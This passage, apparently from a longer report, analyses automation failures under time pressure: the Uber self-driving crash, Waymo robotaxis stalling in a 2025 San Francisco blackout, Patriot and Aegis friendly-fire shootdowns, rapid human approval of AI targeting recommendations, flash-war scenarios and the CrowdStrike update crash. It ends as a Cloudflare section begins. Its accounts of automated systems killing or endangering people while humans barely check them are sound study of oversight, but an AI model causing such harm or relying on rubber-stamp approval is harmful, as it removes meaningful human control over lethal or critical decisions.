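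The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, described the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software relied mainly on cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
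| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency; starts a one-second delay | |
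| About 1 | | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at about 39 miles an hour | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software took another 4.4 seconds to recognise that the car was going to hit her. This was mainly because the software stopped using the record of where an object had been whenever it reclassified that object. Without that record, it could not work out that she was crossing the road.

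Its other assumptions made this worse. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people who cross outside a marked crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take control in that time, but the car gave no sound or light to signal that the delay had begun.

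Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within limits that Uber had set. The deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, and it could not increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

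A short calculation shows how much each part of this design mattered. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency, and it was travelling at 19.3 metres per second. The speed at impact after braking is:

impact speed = √(initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance)

Tempe's police calculated that the car could have slowed at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to take effect, about 16.5 metres would have remained for braking. The impact speed would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 9 × 16.5), or 8.7 metres per second, about 19 miles an hour. After the one-second delay, less than 4 metres remained, so even instant full braking would have slowed the car only to about 36 miles an hour.

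Even without the delay, the car would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour, because Uber's own limits made the braking force build up too slowly. But if the software had predicted her path 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time without exceeding those limits.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably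 overstate the system's performance. But Volvo's brakes would have come on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, which suggests that a simpler system could have done much better by braking at once.

### The operator's delay and the official verdict

The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The pedestrian appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much farther than the video shows.

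She began to steer about a second after looking up. That is slow for a laboratory reaction but quick for someone who has to understand an unexpected scene and choose what to do. The alert probably didn't prompt her to steer, because she started only 0.18 seconds after it sounded, which is less than an average simple reaction time. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control in three seconds. To give her that long again, the final alert would have had to sound three seconds before the impact, 15 times as far ahead as it did.

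The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The board does not assign legal fault in its findings.

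It is reasonable to put the operator first, because she had the clearest opportunity to prevent the death. But the board also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber had good reason to expect it. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people watch less well the longer nothing happens. The camera Uber had fitted to monitor its operators recorded her looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

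Uber had therefore relied on a person as the main protection in an emergency, while giving her almost no warning and a task that people do badly. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving.

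### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses software to do all the driving and does not rely on anyone to take over in a fraction of a second. When a situation is unclear, the car can send a remote worker a request for advice. A wait of a few seconds rarely matters if the car is moving slowly or has stopped, but on 20 December 2025 the waits became much longer.

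A fire at an electrical substation that day cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but that requests for confirmation rose sharply and created a backlog. Cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

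The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo's data for the state regulator listed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) says that each lasted at least two minutes. Waymo said that just over 800 cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars.

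The stalled cars also held up people responding to the power cut. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Waymo had told the state regulator in January that such obstruction happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That description is consistent with SFCTA's count but gives little idea of how serious the delays were.

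City staff also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The mayor reached Waymo's executives much faster by contacting them directly. Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that emergency workers had to move by hand.

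### Why a cautious rule failed

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when its service was small. The rule is sensible for a single car, because a person may notice something the software has misjudged and the wait does little harm. Waymo says the rule also worked during smaller power cuts. In December, a larger power cut triggered it in hundreds of cars within a few hours.

Staffing for remote help normally depends on requests being unrelated. One car meets a fallen branch while another needs someone to check for a passenger's lost bag, and such requests average out across a large fleet. If unrelated requests average 800 an hour, the total typically varies by only about 28, the square root of 800. A power cut prompts many cars to request help at once, so the requests no longer average out.

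The backlog formula shows how suddenly the change can happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 remote workers each take a minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. Cars across the country normally send 800 an hour. During a power cut, each car in the affected area reaches five unlit traffic lights an hour and asks for confirmation at one of them.

| Cars in the dark area | Requests an hour | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a new request |
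|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | None | Seconds |
| 150 | 950 | None | Seconds |
| 400 | 1,200 | No spare capacity | Unpredictable |
| 600 | 1,400 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 1,600 | 400 | 20 minutes |

The rule would appear safe in a test with one car, or even in a real power cut with 150. The backlog would not grow forever, because a car already waiting sends no new requests, but that car would still be standing in the road. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately may answer one car while another is still blocking its way.

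Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars crossed dark junctions thousands of times. But the software determined how often they asked for help, so Waymo could not have fixed the problem through management alone.

Waymo could also reduce the number of requests without hiring anyone if it stopped sending cars into the area. It eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over, then returned them to depots in groups. Its staff explained at a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Waymo says its cars handled the outage at first and the trouble grew by evening, but the head of the city's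 emergency department remembers problems beginning almost immediately. If she is right, Waymo had a good deal of warning before the queue reached its worst.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request help less often. It sent the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented example, if cars requested help at one dark light in 20 instead of one in five, 800 cars would add only 200 requests an hour. The total would be 1,000, which the 20 workers could handle. Without the update, the company would need at least 27 workers to keep up.

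This remedy gives up some of the protection that the checks provided. Whether that matters depends on how often remote staff told a car not to go when its software would have gone, and Waymo has not published that figure. The update also covers only power cuts. A flood or an earthquake could cause some other problem that makes hundreds of cars request help from the same staff at once.

The company told the city that it had also changed how its staff respond to power cuts, given hotline workers more training, and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It said it had improved its ability to add staff during a major incident, but would not say how many people it had added. City officials also wanted Waymo's software to receive their alerts about areas to avoid, but the company did not commit to that at the hearing.

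### What companies revealed about remote staff in 2026

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often those people step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once and some of the staff deal with collisions or talk to police. The December figure may have been different. Without knowing how many requests the staff receive and how long each one takes, nobody outside the company can calculate how large a power cut 70 people could handle.

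The companies argue that their vehicles stay safe even if nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that one of Aurora's driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo similarly told the senator in its own letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before one arrives. Both of Waymo's claims may be true of an ordinary day but are little help in judging a bad one. An average over millions of miles would not show a single evening of long waits, and cars that normally resolve their own requests can give a misleading impression of how many staff they need.

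Much of the political argument has been about how far Waymo's remote staff are from the cars. About half of them work in the Philippines, and at the March hearing a city supervisor asked how the company could justify relying on them in an emergency. Waymo's representative replied that their location had made no difference in December. The transmission times support his answer on speed. A message takes a median of 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and the overseas staff, compared with 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States, and the extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with a two-minute stoppage.

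The senator's office is more worried about transmission delay. It found typical one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, with a worst case of 500 at one. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research applies most directly to Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. It applies less to staff who only give advice, because the car's software still handles sudden hazards, and nobody has established what delay would make advice unsafe.

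Fast answers can also be wrong. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. All the companies assured the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Staff rushing to clear a backlog would have less time to avoid giving incorrect information.

A California law passed in 2024 requires companies, from 1 July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a person by telephone within 30 seconds, less than a hundredth of the time the San Francisco dispatcher spent on hold. No federal standard limits how long a car may stand in a junction while it waits for a person to respond.

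## Air defence and targeting, where waiting also costs lives

A driverless car that needs advice can usually stop and wait for it, but an air defence crew has to decide while a missile is approaching. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, an army unit with a radar and launchers that fire at aircraft and missiles, failed to intercept it because a timing error in its software had grown during a long period of continuous use. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction. They did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

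Twelve years later, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Making crews wait longer before firing might have saved those aircraft, but it would also let more real missiles through.

### How much time a missile leaves

A crew has much less time than the missile takes to arrive, because the interceptor also needs time to reach it:

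time left for the crew = (*D* − *r*) ÷ *v* − *r* ÷ *u* − *s*

The radar detects the missile at distance *D*, and the interceptor must meet it at distance *r*. The missile flies at speed *v* and the interceptor at average speed *u*. The software takes time *s* to establish a track and classify it. Suppose the radar detects an object 80 kilometres away, the interceptor flies at 1 kilometre a second and must meet the object 15 kilometres away, and the software needs 10 seconds.

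| Approaching object | Speed | Time until it arrives | Time left for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.25 km/s | 320 seconds | 235 seconds |
| Anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals | 1 km/s | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 2 km/s | 40 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The distances are invented and the paths are straight lines, but the speeds are realistic. An operator facing the anti-radiation missile uses all the available time by spending 15 seconds studying the screen, 20 seconds asking another unit by radio and 5 seconds deciding. With the ballistic missile, time runs out before the operator can finish studying the screen. If six anti-radiation missiles arrive together and each approval takes 10 seconds, the crew can approve only four shots in time.

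Patriot therefore has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator approves (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the automatic mode came about. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

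Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many friendly aircraft to confuse with enemy ones. The automatic mode also gives operators few ways to influence an engagement once it starts. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. That changed after Patriot's use against Iraqi missiles in 1991, which the Army regarded as a success. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, but by 2002 the Army had made it the default in its official guidance, according to Kahn and colleagues.

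### The Tornado

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that in 2003 Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and that none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. If the software had misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine correct ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

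At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile flying straight towards it. The Patriot crew, who had about one minute to decide, sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

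The software misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the Army had programmed it with very broad criteria, based on such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification system had also failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit may not have shown the fault.

The crew had few other ways to check. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had been trained on generic threats but not on how to recognise a false alarm.

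The inquiry found that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the crew could not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent.

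Accounts of the shootdown are unclear about which mode the battery was in. The British summary calls it "autonomous", but only in the sense that it was cut off from headquarters. Hawley implies that batteries generally ran in automatic mode at that time. But the British summary also says the crew launched the missile, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says people kept the final decision to fire in both 2003 shootdowns. The battery's crew therefore probably approved the shot. If so, their approval added little protection, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

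### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April this arrangement failed, and a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor got closer, it searched for the missile with its own sensor and found the F/A-18 instead.

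The US Central Command's summary, in a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, differs in part. It says that two batteries and a coordination centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and that the second battery detected it seconds after the first. *Machine Failing* gives an explanation that could fit both versions. When nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The second battery may therefore have seemed to confirm the first battery's detection when the two radars had created the error together.

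Crews already had reason to doubt such tracks. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with Patriot units during the war, described screens showing missiles that did not exist. He also described a technician from the manufacturer running into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" (reposted by the AI Incident Database). But crews had only a few seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, which was too little time to investigate a doubtful track properly.

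An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, and the standby arrangement had turned a routine command to get ready into a command to fire. A better design would have kept the two commands separate.

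After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that waiting for permission is often impractical against ballistic missiles, and that it was lucky no more missiles arrived. The Army later added checks to its chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and operators still made similar mistakes in tests when they faced situations they hadn't practised.

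### What the Navy did differently

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job at sea, and Kahn and colleagues found the two systems' functions very similar. Either can leave identification to people or automate it, and either can fire by itself while a person stands ready to stop it.

The services used these functions differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy preferred people to make the decisions. Several sailors helped identify each radar track, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an automated mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty and recommended sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But it also told crews to assume the contact was hostile if time was short and they could not get a correct reply. The crew that shot down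 the Tornado did something similar.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

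*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the software's design. One engineer argued in the 1970s that the display should show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the designers did not include this, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat. There is also some evidence that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. When they asked about the old number, they may have received data on an American aircraft descending to land on a carrier elsewhere. If so, even a sceptical and well-trained crew could have misread the situation.

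Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies play a significant part in automation bias, and that favouring either people or machines leaves some risk of accidents. The second conclusion is well supported, since each approach led to at least one fatal error. The evidence for the first is weaker, because the comparison shows that two services can use similar technology differently, but not how much this affected the number of mistakes. It also rests on a few accidents in different decades, and Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles in airspace crowded with allied aircraft. A fair test would compare how many correct and incorrect decisions each service made in similar conditions.

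Patriot's success may also have encouraged misplaced trust, regardless of the Army's policy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing automation bias in American military cadets and the public, cites a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The identification equipment had also performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and changes in doctrine could have made crews more careful but would not have fixed the equipment.

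### Approving targets from a list

Target-recommendation systems search intelligence for people, buildings or equipment that an armed force might attack, and officers then approve or reject the results. Officers usually have time to examine any one recommendation properly, but the software can recommend far more targets than they could previously find.

The best-known figures come from Israel's use of such systems in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that one system had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in the past. Kochavi was a senior insider, but he had an interest in presenting the technology as a success. The military says that its software only makes recommendations and that an analyst must identify each target independently.

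The figure for approval time has weaker support. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must check each target against international law and the military's own rules.

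Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule requiring independent checks doesn't show how long officers spend on them. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would show this, but the military has not published any. When doctors approve insurance refusals in bulk, there is the same doubt about whether anyone has really reviewed each case.

If officers had spent 20 seconds on every one of the 37,000 names, the work would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person. An average reader reads about 80 words in 20 seconds. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, which 50 reviewers could complete in about seven weeks. If the 20-second figure is accurate, it reflects a choice about staff and pace, because people could have done longer reviews.

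American figures come from military exercises rather than a war. Emelia Probasco, one of Kahn's co-authors, reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With an AI-assisted system, about 20 people had matched the work of a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 in the Iraq war. If those 20 people shared the 1,000 decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That figure is calculated from the corps' goal and does not show how long anyone spends on a real strike.

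Commentary from 2026 describes further acceleration but gives no such counts. A Financial Times column from March, which The Straits Times ran as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, says the time between finding a target and attacking it has shrunk from hours to minutes or even seconds. That month, Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US government's Digital Service, wrote in Military Times that recent leaks suggested AI may already influence where American bombs land. Both are opinion pieces, and neither includes a reply from the military.

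Dickerson's main example of meaningless approval is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often with unexplained error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. It gave six overdoses, three of them fatal, and in one case the operator restarted it several times without realising that each restart delivered another dose. A targeting officer whose approvals are nearly always routine could fall into the same habit.

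### When machine speed is worth the risk

The case for machine speed is strongest when many missiles are approaching a defended place. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that people cannot cope with such an attack if they must approve every shot, and that close supervision can itself cause deaths. The interceptors target weapons already in flight, and delay removes the chance to stop them.

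A simple rule shows how much depends on what the target might be. If *p* is the probability that the target is a real missile, firing saves lives on average when:

*p* × deaths if a real missile gets through > (1 − *p*) × deaths if the target is friendly

If a missile could kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, and the target might instead be a Tornado with a crew of two, firing saves lives on average when *p*, the probability that the target is hostile, is above about 7%. If a ship could lose 37 sailors, as the USS Stark did in an Iraqi attack in 1987, and the target might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the crew should fire only if *p* is above about 89%. This comparison ignores the value of waiting, which can be large when the target's next movement would show what it is, and military law does not treat all deaths alike. But it shows why a policy that makes sense for a battery in a war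 zone can be reckless near a civilian air route.

The case for human judgment is strongest when the target is a person or a building and the attacking force is not in immediate danger. Radar can measure speed and height, but judging whether someone is a fighter or whether a family is in the house depends on evidence that may be old, ambiguous or missing from the system. An attack also can't be undone. Some targets disappear quickly, such as a missile launcher that drives away after firing, so waiting can still lead to deaths. Waiting an extra half hour usually does much less harm when the target is a person who has been on a target list for a week.

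Human judgment helps only if the person has the time and knowledge to use it. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer who writes for the Modern War Institute, warns that faster decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand how a system reached its answer. He also thinks armies will rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit it.

### The fear of a flash war

A *flash war* would be a conflict that starts or spreads because opposing automated forces react to each other faster than people can stop them. The name comes from the 2010 flash crash. For example, one side's drone might turn unexpectedly, and the other side's defences might treat this as an attack and fire. The first side's systems might then attack those defences before either government knew what had happened.

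No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from related accidents and simulations. In 1979, American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Officers stopped the response because they had minutes to check other sensors, which showed no missiles.

A smaller incident from the Iraq war is closer to how people fear errors will spread. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody died. The pilot was human and the exchange went no further, but a mistaken signal from one system was enough to provoke an attack from its own side.

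Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, tested the idea in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game cannot show how likely this is in reality, because its designers had to guess how future weapons would behave. The risk is probably lower where governments keep people in charge of the most dangerous steps. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that automation in nuclear forces has mostly relied on mature technology and often leaves the decision to launch to people.

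Fighting is harder to pause than trading. In 2010 a single exchange could stop all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades afterwards. Hostile armed forces have no shared authority to impose a pause, and each would fear that the other might use a pause to attack. They could still agree in peacetime on limits for automated weapons near each other's forces, or keep a line open for reporting accidents, but a telephone call would be too slow to interrupt fighting that lasts seconds.

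### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version requires the following:

- Designers must leave the people who command and operate a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.
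- The military must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions.
- Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show clearly what the system is doing.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

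The directive exempts some defences from that senior approval, including operator-supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks. These systems may target only objects such as missiles, not people. The exemption covers the situation where the argument for machine speed is strongest.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that the United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because "control" could imply that a person must constantly direct the weapon. The paper distinguishes limits that designers build in beforehand from an operator's ability to stop an attack in progress, which it treats as a last resort. A crew with 7.5 seconds would have to depend almost entirely on the built-in limits.

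The rule on clear controls applies to the F/A-18 case, in which an officer gave an order without realising it would fire a missile. But the word "appropriate" leaves much to interpretation, and Hawley's experience suggests that a general requirement can have little effect. Earlier rules required "positive human control" of Patriot without clearly defining it, and he says officials were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the controls. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision. It covers weapons, so it probably does not apply to software that only recommends targets, even if an officer approves each one in 20 seconds.

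## A faulty file sent to every machine: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Computer security companies face a milder version of the air defence problem. If they send an update too late, an attack may get through, but if they send it without enough checking, the update itself can do the damage. CrowdStrike sells software that looks for intruders on its customers' computers. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Because attackers change their methods quickly, both companies send their machines small files of instructions without waiting for the next software release. A faulty file from CrowdStrike in July 2024, and another from Cloudflare in November 2025, made machines around the world fail together.

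### How CrowdStrike's file passed its checks

CrowdStrike's program, the Falcon sensor, receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, is a file of behaviour patterns for an existing sensor to look for. In July 2024 CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers had much less control over when they received them.

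In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch for nearly five months because every pattern that used the template had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read a 21st value. Both the 12 automated test cases and the four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April used a wildcard there.

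On 19 July the mismatch caused a crash in five steps:

1. CrowdStrike released two more sets of patterns, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field.
2. The validator, a program that checks files before release, compared the new patterns with the template's definition. Both had 21 fields, so the file passed.
3. Sensors on customers' computers received the file and, the next time Windows reported relevant activity, looked for the 21st value.
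4. The list held only 20 values, and the sensor had no check to stop it reading past the end. It read whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address.
5. Nothing valid was stored at that address, so Windows shut down with an error screen.

When an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program crashes. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same mistake stops the whole computer. Security companies accept this risk because software in the kernel can detect when programs start and files change, and block malicious ones.

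A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. Loading the file on a few test computers would probably have revealed the fault, but CrowdStrike relied on a stress test from March, the validator and the success of the earlier files. Microsoft's certification tests could not have caught the problem because they cover each new version of the sensor with the pattern files current at the time, and later files reach customers without these tests.

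### Minutes to deliver, days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The company's timeline doesn't separate the time staff took to notice the crashes from the time they took to respond. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected.

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. The true number is probably higher, because Microsoft based its estimate on crash reports that customers had shared, according to Vumetric's *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024). The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

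A computer that had already crashed could not easily download the corrected file. The sensor starts before most other programs, so after a restart it could read the faulty file and crash the computer again before the corrected file had downloaded. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the computer another way, for example from a specially prepared USB drive, and delete the faulty file. Computers with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. To repair a cloud server, administrators had to detach its virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and move the disk back.

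If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million computers would need about 2.1 million hours of work. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to help (Microsoft, 2024). If they had done all the repairs themselves, each would have worked for nearly 18 days without a break. But customers' own staff did much of the work, and some computers recovered after a restart. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. The next day it added the faulty file to its list of known threats, which allowed some computers with good network connections to recover by themselves.

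By the evening of 24 July, more than 97% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, nearly 11 days after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. Repair took about 200 times as long as the file had been available. These percentages overstate the progress of the repair because they include computers that never crashed. Even if CrowdStrike had no sensors beyond the 8.5 million affected, 3% would be 255,000 computers. The 1% still offline on 29 July was within the normal weekly variation, so the number of sensors online no longer showed how many computers still needed repair.

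Withdrawing the file sooner would have spared many computers, but it would not have fixed those that had already crashed. The fault did so much damage mainly because it disabled the connection CrowdStrike needed to correct it.

### Why Cloudflare's service came and went

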